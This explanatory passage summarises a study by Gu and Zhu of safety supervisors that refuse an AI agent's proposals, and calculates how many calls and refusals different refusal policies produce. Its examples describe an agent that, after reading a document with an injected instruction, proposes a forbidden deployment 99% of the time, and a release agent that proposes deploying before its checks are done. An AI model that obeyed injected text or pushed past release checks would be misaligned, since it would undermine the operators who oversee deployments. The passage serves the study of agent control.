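Gu and Zhu prove that the most permissive safe supervisor can cause arbitrarily more refusals than a stricter one. Suppose an agent can either finish a task directly or first open a document that contains an injected instruction to deploy. Opening the document is safe because the harness will refuse the deployment, but after reading it, the agent proposes to deploy 99% of the time and to finish 1% of the time.

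If half of the agent's first proposals are to open the document, the workflow makes an average of 1 + 0.5/0.01 = 51 model calls under the most permissive supervisor. A stricter supervisor blocks every proposal to open the document, so the agent keeps proposing until it chooses the direct route, which takes two calls on average. As the 99% approaches 100%, the first average grows without limit while the second stays at two.

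A cap of 20 calls per run limits the cost but doesn't ensure that the run finishes. With the most permissive supervisor, about 41% of runs would reach the cap without finishing, compared with about one in a million under the stricter one.

Gu and Zhu use an estimate of how often the agent proposes each action to calculate which safe actions the supervisor should also refuse. To minimise model calls, it should refuse an action if the agent would need more calls on average to finish after taking it than it needs now. A wrong estimate can't make the supervisor unsafe, but it can greatly increase the number of calls. In one example, the agent makes an average of 100 calls instead of two.

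They apply this to the release agent, which has to run tests and a security scan in either order. In their example, the agent first proposes each check with probability 0.425 and otherwise makes an unusable proposal. If the scan runs first, the agent then proposes the tests with probability 0.85. If the tests run first, it proposes a premature deployment with probability h and otherwise proposes the scan.

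Suppose the agent has just proposed running the tests first. If the harness agrees, the agent needs an average of 1/(1 − h) more proposals before it runs the scan. If the harness refuses, the agent needs 1/0.425 proposals to run the scan and another 1/0.85 to run the tests. Refusing is therefore better if

1/(1 − h) > 1/0.425 + 1/0.85 = 60/17,

or h > 43/60, which is about 72%. When h is 90%, putting the scan first avoids an average of 3.2 refusals per run. A single monitor place can enforce this order: the scan adds a mark, and the tests need that mark to start.

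The threshold depends entirely on these made-up probabilities, so an operator shouldn't apply it to a real agent. The calculation also assumes that a refusal doesn't change what the agent proposes next, but a real model might adapt, repeat itself or give up.

It also assumes that the harness doesn't reveal which actions the supervisor permits. Sikaroudi's Concordat instead offers the model only the tools it may use at that point, which could avoid many refusals. However, Gu and Zhu point out that revealing the permitted actions would immediately give an attacker information that refusals reveal only one proposal at a time.
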